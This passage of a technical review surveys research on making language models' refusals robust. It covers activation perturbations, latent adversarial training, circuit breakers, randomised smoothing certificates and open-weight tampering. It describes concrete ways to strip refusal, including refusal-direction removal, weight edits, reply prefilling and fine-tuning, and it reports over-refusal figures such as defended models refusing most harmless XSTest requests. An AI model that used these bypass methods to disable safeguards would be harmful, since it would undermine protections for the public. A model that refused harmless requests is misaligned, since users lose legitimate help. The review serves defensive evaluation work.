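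Gu and colleagues tried this with noise of relative size 1. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training, uses random perturbations despite its name. It adds noise at layers where random perturbations had previously stopped the model from refusing, and trains the model to give its original, safe response. They trained for only 20 steps, then averaged the new weights with the original ones, choosing the proportions so that accuracy on a commonsense reasoning test fell by no more than five percentage points.

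On held-out examples, the success rate of random perturbations at the most vulnerable layer fell from 60% to 28% for the Llama 3.2 3B chat model, from 36% to 13% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 35% to 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. These rates do not describe typical requests, because the examples came from cases in which random perturbations had already succeeded on at least one model.

Under the flat-boundary model, such improvements might make little difference to an attacker. They would correspond to increasing the distance to the boundary from 0.6% to 1.9% of the activation's length for Qwen, and from 0.6% to 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. These distances are only illustrative, and the most vulnerable layer also changed during training.

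The main results cover only random perturbations. Gu and colleagues had a gradient attack that worked much better than random perturbations on the original models, but they do not report how it performed after training in their evaluation of the defence. Training and testing could also have shared the same few noise vectors, since their attack experiments used a fixed random seed. If so, the model might have learned to resist those particular vectors. Testing with new random vectors would show whether it had.

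Casper and colleagues provide the closest controlled comparison, between latent adversarial training and training under random perturbations of the same length. In the image experiments, adversarial perturbations gave all the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. In text classification, adversarial perturbations did best where accuracy and robustness were most evenly balanced, but random ones were sometimes competitive elsewhere. On Llama 2, random perturbations could also strengthen a backdoor.

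This suggests that random noise is a weaker training signal than adversarial perturbations, but the tests used backdoors and attacks on inputs, not optimised perturbations of activations. It is not yet known whether training with noise makes a language model harder to attack through its activations.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence can also fail because it was tested with an attack suited to the original model. Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024 as an alternative to training the model to refuse. Assogba and colleagues describe the method as training a model so that its internal representations of harmful content become perpendicular to those in the original model. When a reply starts to turn harmful, the activations no longer support a coherent continuation, and the model tends to produce nonsense.

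Circuit breaking does not depend on recognising a particular attack, and the original evaluation found strong resistance even to perturbations of the input embeddings. Later in 2024, Schwinn and Geisler made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and reached a success rate of 100% against the circuit-breaker models. The earlier success rates were low because the original attack searched poorly for perturbations that work. But the new attack put no limit on the length of the perturbation, so circuit breakers might still have increased the minimum length needed to succeed.

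Assogba and colleagues also report that circuit breakers reduced fluency to almost zero on three of four models, which gave the method a poor overall score. But they measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, which the method is meant to answer with nonsense. The low score does not by itself show that the models became worse at answering ordinary requests.

Latent adversarial training has a related problem, because it changes the refusal direction that an attacker would use. In 2025, Abbas and colleagues computed the differences between Llama 2 7B's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then looked for the directions that explained most of the variation in those differences. Two directions explained about 75% of the variation after latent adversarial training, considerably more than after ordinary safety training or training with perturbed embeddings.

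The trained model resisted attacks using refusal directions from the other models better than those models did. But when Abbas and colleagues removed the trained model's own refusal direction, the attack was more effective than the same attack on the other models. Training had concentrated refusal in a form that was easier to extract. An evaluator who reused the original model's direction would have overestimated the defence.

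Coalson and Hong's results fit this account on three of four models. With the mean-difference direction removed, Llama 3 8B answered 51.5% of harmful requests after latent adversarial training, 2.0% after extended refusal training, and none after training with perturbed embeddings. The three methods ranked in the same order on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 9B, however, latent adversarial training reduced the rate to zero and extended refusal training left it at 42.5%, so latent adversarial training does not always concentrate refusal.

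An evaluator should therefore build new attacks against the finished model, recomputing the refusal direction from that model's activations and running new gradient searches. If a search stalls, the evaluator should change its loss and step sizes. If the defence works by making the model produce nonsense, the search should target coherent harmful replies, not just the absence of a refusal.

### Robustness outside the training conditions

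A model can pass a thorough test along refusal directions and still fail in other ways. After fail-closed training, Llama 3 8B had the lowest average success rate of any defended model against six text attacks, at 0.5%. But when Coalson and Hong supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeing reply, it completed between 83.5% and 87.5% of the harmful answers. On Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 14B, the same training kept the completion rate at or below 5.5%. Training perturbed the activations behind the decision to refuse, and on Llama this apparently did not teach the model to stop once an answer had begun.

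The choice of training requests also matters. Yu and colleagues found that successful token attacks on ReFAT's Llama model often moved the conversation into another language or into slang. They computed the refusal direction with ordinary English instructions, so removing it in training may not have covered how the model represents requests in other languages or slang. They suggest using more varied instructions.

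Developers must also choose which layers to perturb and how large to make the perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that both choices strongly affected the results, though they tested only models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Casper and colleagues got their best results at relatively early layers, such as the third of 24 in the text classifier. They describe the method as less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and warn that it could create false confidence in a model's safety.

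Training against perturbations can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Coalson and Hong measured compliance with ordinary instructions and with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original models complied with 95.4% of these requests on average, weighting the two sets equally. The rate fell to 77.6% after latent adversarial training and to 88.5% after fail-closed training. On XSTest alone, latent adversarial training reduced compliance from 72% to 10% for Llama 2 7B, but only from 94% to 86% for Qwen2.5 14B.

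Part of this loss may come from how the replies were scored. For Llama 3 8B after latent adversarial training, Coalson and Hong report 60% compliance on XSTest, while Yu and colleagues report 98%. Coalson and Hong searched 50 replies for refusal phrases, a method that can mistake a cautious answer for a refusal. Yu and colleagues had three language models judge 100 replies.

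## When noise can support a worst-case guarantee

Noise can support a worst-case guarantee through randomised smoothing, in which the system runs many times with new random noise each time and decides by majority vote. The guarantee covers every perturbation up to a certain length. Passing a test with random noise does not rule out a nearby failure, and neither does training against chosen perturbations.

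### How randomised smoothing works

Suppose a base model f sorts an input x into one of two classes, such as "refuse" and "answer". Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn f into a smoothed model g, which returns the class that f chooses most often when x has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to it. Let p be the probability that f chooses the winning class on a noisy copy. They prove that g gives the same answer for every perturbation of x shorter than

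R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

An attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the attacker can change only some of the votes. The winning share falls most when f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It then drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. This is the same expression as in the half-space formula, which assumed a flat boundary, but the proof here covers every model because a flat boundary is the worst case.

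Since nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 more to count how often that class wins. From the count they calculate a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is above one half, they put it into the formula and report the radius. Otherwise they abstain. The procedure took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph.

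The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the lower limit on p is only 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but makes the inputs harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images for this reason. Their best system for a radius of 0.5 had an ordinary accuracy of 67% on ImageNet and guaranteed the correct answer at that radius for 49% of images. For their best system at a radius of 3, these figures were 44% and 12%.

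### The guarantee belongs to the averaged system

The radius R applies only to the smoothed system g, not to f alone. Suppose again that f fails only inside a narrow tube that starts 1% of the activation's length away. An attacker who pushes the activation into the tube and runs f once will make it fail. If g receives the same perturbed activation, its noise moves nearly every copy out of the tube, and the majority still refuses. A certificate of 3% for g would therefore be correct even though f has a failure at 1%.

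A developer could smooth a language model's activations by adding noise at one layer, generating a reply from each noisy copy, and having a judge classify the replies. The system would refuse if most replies were refusals. The theorem covers this procedure because f can be any function, including a random one.

With d at 4,096 and noise as long as the activation, σ is again 1/64 of the activation's length. If the lower limit on the share of refusals is 99%, then

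R = 2.33 × 1/64 ≈ 3.6% of the activation's length

With 100,000 copies that all refuse, the radius rises only to about 6%.

This example covers one token. If the developer adds independent noise of the same size at each of 100 tokens, the 3.6% limit applies to the combined length of the perturbation across all of them. If an attacker perturbs every token equally, the guarantee covers only up to 0.36% per token. For comparison, the shortest effective push along the refusal direction described earlier had a relative size of 2% at each token, or a combined length of 20% over 100 tokens. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes that an attacker makes at a later layer, after the noise.

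### Noise on a language model's embeddings

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this design. Its defence, RESTA, makes ten copies of a request and adds noise to the embeddings of the user's tokens in each. The model predicts a next token from each copy, and the most common prediction goes into the reply. After 20 tokens, the model continues from the clean embeddings, because a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as a refusal. This limits the extra computation to the first 20 tokens.

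On Vicuna 13B, RESTA reduced the success rate of prompts from a gradient-guided token search from 94% to 9%. The model's score on one test of helpfulness fell from 61.5% to 57.7%, and its accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 47% to 31.4%. RESTA was less effective against prompts that another language model had rewritten. It reduced their success rate from 84.1% to 30.4%, at a noise level that reduced helpfulness further.

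These are measured success rates, and Hase and colleagues offer no certificate. Their attack prompts came from a public collection, so the tests did not include an attacker who adapts to RESTA. Ten copies are also too few for a useful guarantee, because even if all ten agreed, the lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence would be 50.1%, and the radius would be almost zero. The noise behind these results also changes only the length of each embedding, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires noise in every direction.

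### Certificates for changes to text

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, changes random characters in a prompt and takes a majority vote over the replies. Its original guarantee assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed but did not drop to zero.

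They therefore allow a share ε of the altered suffixes to keep working, and estimate ε from experiments. In their example, ten copies are enough for a 95% chance of stopping an attack if at most 5% of suffixes still work after six or more changes. Running ten copies takes little compute, but the 5% comes from known attacks, and a new attack's suffixes might keep working more often. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) similarly argues that this kind of certificate gives no guarantee when an attack isn't where the proof assumes or isn't fragile enough.

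*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) limits the number of tokens an attacker replaces but assumes nothing else about how attacks behave. It certifies a safety detector, a language model instructed to flag harmful requests, rather than the model that answers. In the main test, the noise has a 10% chance of replacing each token with a random one. Using a million noisy copies per request, the paper guarantees that a smoothed GPT-4o detector would still flag a harmful request after an average of 2.02 token replacements.

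That is close to the largest useful guarantee for these short requests because, by the researchers' annotation, an attacker could replace only about 2.12 tokens on average before the request might stop being harmful. In a separate setting, where the attacker could change only a padded region after the first ten tokens, a Llama 3 8B detector had an average radius of 6.41 tokens.

These results depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed detector flags a request if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, about one in 22,000, look harmful. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 10% or 50%, the average radius fell to zero. A variant that masks tokens instead of replacing them shows why. If the noise masks 10% of tokens, it hides any single changed token in only 10% of copies. In the worst case, the detector misclassifies all the other copies, so the proof can guarantee at most a 10%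 share of harmful verdicts. This limit falls to 1% with two changed tokens and 0.1% with three. A developer who used such a low threshold would need tens of thousands of runs to decide a borderline request.

The same reasoning shows a problem with a newer certificate. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide a random part of the user's tokens, fine-tune Llama 3 8B to handle the gaps, and take a majority vote over 100,000 masked copies of the prompt. With 70% of the tokens visible, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against one attack. But at that setting a single changed token is visible in 70% of the copies, which is enough to reverse the majority.

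The error is that their theorem doesn't follow from their proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides every changed token. The proof requires the winning class to lead by more than 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ. With one changed token and 70% of tokens visible, ρ is 0.3, so the proof requires a lead of 140 percentage points, which is impossible, and it guarantees nothing at this setting. Cheng and colleagues also found that the success rate of a token search fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This test result doesn't depend on the theorem, but it doesn't provide a guarantee either.

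### Certificates for text and images together

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a safety filter that reads a text and an image together. The method replaces random tokens in the text and adds Gaussian noise to the image. It gives one guarantee for both inputs, because an attacker could stay within the limits of two separate certificates and still change the joint decision.

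They tested it on pairs whose text and image each look safe alone but are unsafe together. Among 100 pairs for which at least one method gave a guarantee, the average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also change one token of an added suffix. The average text limit was 3.07 tokens, but it fell to 0.33 if the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text. The full calculation used 10,000 noisy copies and took about 500 seconds per pair on an H100 data-centre chip.

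Delattre and colleagues use the same low threshold as Chen and colleagues. For Gaussian noise alone, a threshold τ in place of one half changes the radius to

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

In the activation example, this would raise the radius from 3.6% to about 9.7%. But the system would then refuse a harmless request whenever more than one in 22,000 noisy copies refused it.

### Why these certificates do not protect activations

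A text certificate assumes a limit on how many tokens an attacker changes. Editing activations changes no tokens, so the edit is within every such limit, however large its effect. The edited activation may also be one that no text could produce.

A certificate for embeddings doesn't carry over to text either, because replacing one token usually moves its embedding a long way. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a safe radius in embedding space and finds that only a small fraction of token replacements have negligible effects on the output.

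*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) averages a model's internal features over noisy inputs and guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the features of the original and perturbed inputs. Here too, the guarantee assumes that the attacker changes the input, so it does not cover an attacker who edits the features directly.

Even a certificate for activations would cover only the smoothed system. The noise and the vote are steps in the program that runs the model, so anyone who has the weights can leave them out and run f once, and the certificate doesn't apply to that output. Latent adversarial training changes the weights themselves, so its effect doesn't depend on those steps.

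### Estimating rare failures

A developer may also want to know how often a model fails without any averaging. If failures are rare, plain sampling is inefficient. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, a test of 500 replies finds no failure 95% of the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tests with few samples can miss. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always picked the most likely token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. The additional failures came from ordinary token sampling, without any jailbreak or perturbation.

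To estimate such rates with fewer replies, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They first make an unsafe copy of the model by steering its activations against refusal, so that harmful replies become common. They sample k replies from this copy and calculate

estimated failure rate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if a judge finds reply xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, P is the probability that the original model would write that reply, and Q is the probability that the unsafe copy would. If the copy is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply gets a weight of 1/10,000. These weights correct for the steering, so on average the estimate equals the original model's failure rate.

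The estimate is reliable only if the unsafe copy produces the same kinds of harmful reply as the original. Angell and colleagues keep the copy's replies close to the original's by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities, or by returning to the original model after the first few tokens. They could then estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, and most estimates agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary replies. The method requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the estimate.

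The result is still an average over the replies to one fixed request, and an attacker can change the request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat refusal, and the failure rate often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19%. They could predict the highest rate among new rewordings from a sample of earlier ones, but only because the new and earlier rewordings came from the same source. An attacker can search for wordings, or perturbations, that this source would almost never produce.

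Importance sampling could also estimate how often random perturbations stop a model from refusing. A researcher would draw noise biased towards the suspected boundary, then reweight the results. This could measure failure rates far too low for plain sampling to detect. But even an exact estimate of the failure rate would not reveal a failure region as narrow as the tube.

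## Which attackers can perturb activations, and what open weights change

A perturbation test is informative about an attacker only if the attacker can make the perturbations it covers. A chat user cannot add a vector to the residual stream, but someone who has downloaded the weights can add any vector and also change the layers that process it.

### What each kind of access allows

The mildest case has no attacker. Engineers round a model's weights to save memory, users reword their requests, and developers add steering vectors for ordinary purposes. Random perturbations can estimate how often such changes break refusal only if they resemble those changes, and isotropic noise may not. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that unlearning can be brittle to weight rounding, which is neither isotropic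 nor chosen to cause harm. Applying the actual change and counting the harmful replies is usually a better test, including for benign steering vectors, some of which weaken refusal unintentionally.

A customer of a hosted model can normally send only text, so they can produce only activations that some prompt leads to. Some services also let customers write the start of the model's reply, or fine-tune the model on their own examples, which changes the weights under the provider's supervision.

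Other interfaces give partial control over vectors. A model that accepts images converts each one into vectors, which it processes together with the text vectors. Pixel values can change in small steps, so a gradient search works better on them than on tokens, but the attacker can produce only the vectors that some image maps to. If a system retrieves documents, an attacker may be able to plant text in them, or plant vectors if the system stores vectors and feeds them to the model directly. A steering interface lets the user adjust only a few directions. These usually stand for concepts, so the estimate for random subspaces does not apply, and the operator should search the combinations and strengths that the interface permits.

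An attacker with full access to the weights can carry out all the other attacks too, and can get that access without a public release. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, lists insider compromise and theft as other realistic routes, so a company that keeps its weights private still has to consider this attacker.

| Access | What it allows | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
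| No attacker | Rounding, rewording, steering for other purposes | The real disturbance, or random perturbations that resemble it |
| Text only | Activations that some prompt produces | Search over prompts, with activation search as a supplement |
| Images, stored vectors or steering controls | Some vectors or directions, within limits | Gradient search restricted to what the interface permits |
| Full weights | Any perturbation, weight edit or further training | Weight edits and fine-tuning as well as activation search |

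### Whether activation attacks are too strong a test for text

An attacker who can only send text must find a prompt that produces an activation from which the model answers a harmful request. A perturbation search looks near the starting activation for any activation that leads the model to answer, including ones that no prompt can produce. If it finds one of those, no prompt can reproduce that failure exactly, and fixing it may not make the hosted model any safer.

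Counting suggests that short prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of possible activations. At 15.6 bits per token, there are about 2³¹² possible 20-token prompts, while an activation of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. Prompts would have to be about 4,200 tokens long for there to be as many prompts as activations. But an attacker needs only one prompt that produces an activation in the failure region, and text attacks can move activations far along directions that affect the model's behavior, including the refusal direction.

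A model that passes a perturbation test may also fail against text attacks. The test covers a limited distance around the activations of a particular request, and a disguised version of that request may produce activations far outside that range. Fail-closed training, for instance, made Llama 3 8B resist the removal of all ten training directions, but not attacks in which someone else wrote the start of its reply.

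Che and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether success on one predicts success on the other. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biological knowledge in Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions of the model from each method. A published model brought the total to 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five text attacks and six forms of tampering. Two forms of tampering perturbed activations, at the embeddings or at a hidden layer. Of the other four, one deleted weights, one fine-tuned the model on harmless text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers in different ways. Each attack had to work across many questions, so it could not succeed by feeding the model a particular answer.

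Models that were more vulnerable to perturbed embeddings, perturbed hidden layers, weight deletion or harmless fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. But fine-tuning on biology papers gave the estimate that rarely understated what text attacks can do. The better of its two versions recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute then contributed a text attack that the defence researchers could not see. Fine-tuning still did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. But the correlations were weaker, and Che and colleagues name only weight deletion and harmless fine-tuning as still clearly related to the attack's success. The result is therefore stronger evidence for tampering tests in general than for activation perturbations.

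The 65 models also provide fewer than 65 independent cases, because most are successive versions produced by applying the same eight methods to one original model. In a smaller experiment on refusal, with nine versions of Llama 3 8B, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and the five text attacks, but tampering did correlate well with a company's proprietary attack that spans several turns of conversation.

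A conservative estimate can also be far from the true value. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. For each method, it uses the version with the best balance between forgetting and general ability.

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (the circuit-breaker method) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
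| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Random misdirection with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

With representation rerouting, tampering recovered nearly all of the knowledge, but text attacks recovered almost none. We can't tell from these results whether text attacks are unable to recover the knowledge or the five that were tried were poor. Latent adversarial training did not help in this comparison. TAR was the most resistant, but it made the model much worse at ordinary conversation, and its score on a test of written answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12.

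For a text-only system, a failure under activation perturbation is best treated as a reason to search for text that moves the activations in the same way. Wollschläger and colleagues did this when they found suffixes that suppressed a chosen direction. Even without such a search, tampering results add some information about text attacks. Che and colleagues predicted each model's worst result under text attack from four other attacks. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when they used only text attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering.

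### Why resistance to perturbations is not enough with open weights

Even if latent adversarial training worked perfectly, only the weights it produced would be robust. Anyone with a copy of those weights can change them, and the changed model may then answer harmful requests without any perturbation.

Weight edits can also reproduce activation edits. Adding a constant vector to a layer's output, or removing a direction, has the same effect whether a program does it at every token or the weights do it permanently. Whoever makes the edit can then share the altered model with people who know nothing about activations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

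Fine-tuning can do more than adding any fixed vector, because it changes how each layer responds to different inputs. In Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning for at most 16 steps recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology from every unlearning method that had preserved general ability. With six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points.

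Users of a released model can also leave out defences that sit outside the weights, such as input filters and randomised smoothing. A provider can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to have a problem, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, but no one can withdraw copies of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month.

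A released model is also hard to repair. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) compare open models with open-source software, where anyone can find a flaw and the developer can fix the lines of code responsible. Language models have no equally simple and robust repair, and an attacker can keep using the old version anyway. Casper and colleagues say the realistic aim is to make harmful changes laborious, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard.

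### How defences fare against simple weight edits

Several defences aim to make such attacks harder. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. SEAM ties harmful and ordinary abilities together so that harmful fine-tuning damages the whole model. Both are designed for attackers who fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, instead removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, which requires no training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the edit, on three public datasets.

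| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave little protection. It trains the model to resist learning harmful behaviour but does not remove what the model learned in its original training, so the edit only has to stop the model from refusing.

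These rates count a request as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, which inflates them just as counting success at any layer does. With a single version chosen in advance on other requests, the rates for SEAM were 58%, 84% and 8%. Five versions chosen this way reached 90% on HarmBench, so the attacker doesn't need many tries. The results for TAR are less certain. TAR's HarmBench rate with all 96 versions is 33% in the paper's main results but 77% in its comparison of different numbers of tries. In a later experiment on the same base model, TAR's rate on BeaverTails was 83% rather than 26%.

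Kuo and colleagues then trained models to resist the edit. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the edit's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning attacks as effective as before, at about 77%. Combining the new training with TAR gave success rates of 67% for the edit and 43% for fine-tuning. No combination brought the success rates close to those without an attack.

*INSEP* compares more defences under more attacks, testing its own method and six earlier ones on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks edit the weights, and the fifth supplies the opening of the model's reply. The paper's own method makes the activations of harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, so an attacker who subtracts one average from the other learns little, while further training preserves the model's refusals.

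A score from 0 to 1 combines low harm, coherent and direct answers, few wrongful refusals and retained knowledge. *INSEP*'s method averaged 0.80 and the undefended models 0.47. The six earlier defences averaged between 0.38 and 0.56, and each did worse than no defence on at least one model. In some cases a defence prevented harm mainly by badly damaging the model. For example, after latent adversarial training, the smallest Llama model had a harm score of only 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests.

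The comparison also casts doubt on how well earlier successes transfer. ReFAT had largely protected Llama 3 8B against the removal of its refusal direction. On Qwen2.5 7B, *INSEP* found a harm score of 0.73 with ReFAT under a similar edit, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. The attacker in this test could choose the most effective layer, and ReFAT ran with its published settings rather than ones tuned for Qwen, so a stronger attack and a weaker defence could both have contributed.

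*INSEP* does not test its method against the attacks most likely to defeat it. It excludes harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat and does not test an attacker who searches the defended model for a new direction. Most of the attacks it does test estimate the refusal direction from requests similar to those in the method's training data. The high score therefore shows resistance to known edits, but an attacker with open weights can choose others.

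### Whether newer models resist better

Developers' ordinary safety training might be making refusal harder to remove, even without a special defence. The developer of one removal method reported that editing out a single direction increasingly fails on new models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on five pairs of older and newer open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Young applied two classes of edit to each model, one that removes refusal directions and one that optimises changes to the weights without assuming that refusal lies along a direction. A judge then classified replies to 972 harmful requests.

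Refusal was not consistently harder to remove from newer models than from older ones. After edits along refusal directions, the newer model of a pair refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than the older one. After optimised edits, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only the increase in the OLMo pair under direction-based edits clearly exceeded the variation between runs. The Gemma pair's apparent improvement under the same edits came from a set of requests for malicious code, and it reversed on the public sets of requests.

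Two developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they tested different model pairs, edits or sets of requests. Young ran the optimised edit only once on each model and gave every edit a fixed search budget, so the refusals that remained do not show what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

Another approach is to keep hazardous information out of the training data, so that removing refusal reveals less. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question how much this slows an attacker who fine-tunes the missing knowledge back in. They compared two models with 6.9 billion parameters each, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. After the same amount of fine-tuning on hazardous biology, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions and the unfiltered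 one 68.9%. But when they rescaled some of the filtered model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its outputs, it reached 69.3%.

On questions outside the training set, the filtered model improved from 45.3% to 54.0% with rescaling, compared with the unfiltered model's 60.0%. Filtering may retain some benefit, though each result averages only three runs. Rosati and colleagues also prove that the amount of information a model retains at release cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning, because models with equal information can respond to fine-tuning at very different speeds.

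### Removing refusal and gaining a capability

A model that no longer refuses is only as dangerous as its abilities allow, and a harmful compliance rate doesn't measure those abilities. Young cites an experiment in which removing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied how an attacker could further train gpt-oss-120b, before the company released the model. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% while preserving scores on general benchmarks. They then tried to make it as capable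 as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

In biology, the altered model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused, while the altered model scored higher than the experts. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

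The cybersecurity results separate refusal from ability more clearly, because the original model never refused these tests. Further training improved its score on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, no version succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

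Later open-weight models are more capable. Epoch AI's tracking page *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. The same safeguard failure can matter little in one year's model and a great deal in the next, which is a reason to measure capability again at every release. A refusal test cannot measure capability, whether the perturbations are random or optimised.

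### What developers test before release

OpenAI used the adversarially trained versions to decide whether to publish the weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that attackers could not fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, this level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well.

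The evidence for the second answer has gaps that could bias it in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not adversarially train the competing open models, so they probably underestimated the capabilities already available to attackers. Their own training data was fairly small, so a better-prepared attacker might have got better performance from gpt-oss. Overall, the altered model scored below o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, though the two were about equal in tests by the nonprofit SecureBio.

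If developers compare each release only with existing models, a series of releases can eventually cross a dangerous threshold even though each adds negligible risk over the one before it. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

Few developers seem to have tested this thoroughly. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety tests for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) criticised Meta for releasing its next series of open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. When they wrote in July 2025, developers had no common standard for deciding which models were safe to release, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

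Shared tests would make such decisions easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) collects fine-tuning attacks and defences in one framework and measures both harmfulness and general ability after tampering. Measuring both matters because neither an attack nor a defence is much use if it destroys the model's abilities.

In their review, Casper and colleagues identify 16 open problems for open-weight models, in five areas: filtering training data, training models to resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracking how people modify and use them. Data filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for broad tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from closely related useful ones, such as attacking computer systems from defending them. Researchers also can't yet predict when a model will infer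 something dangerous from harmless-looking data.

Robustness to activation perturbations is one of several measurements relevant to the second and third of these areas. A developer planning an open release would need to fine-tune the model and edit its weights, then measure how often it complies and what it can do when it complies. Reporting the smallest perturbation that defeats refusal would also help others compare defences, though a larger minimum would not show that the release is safe.

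### How far open models trail closed ones

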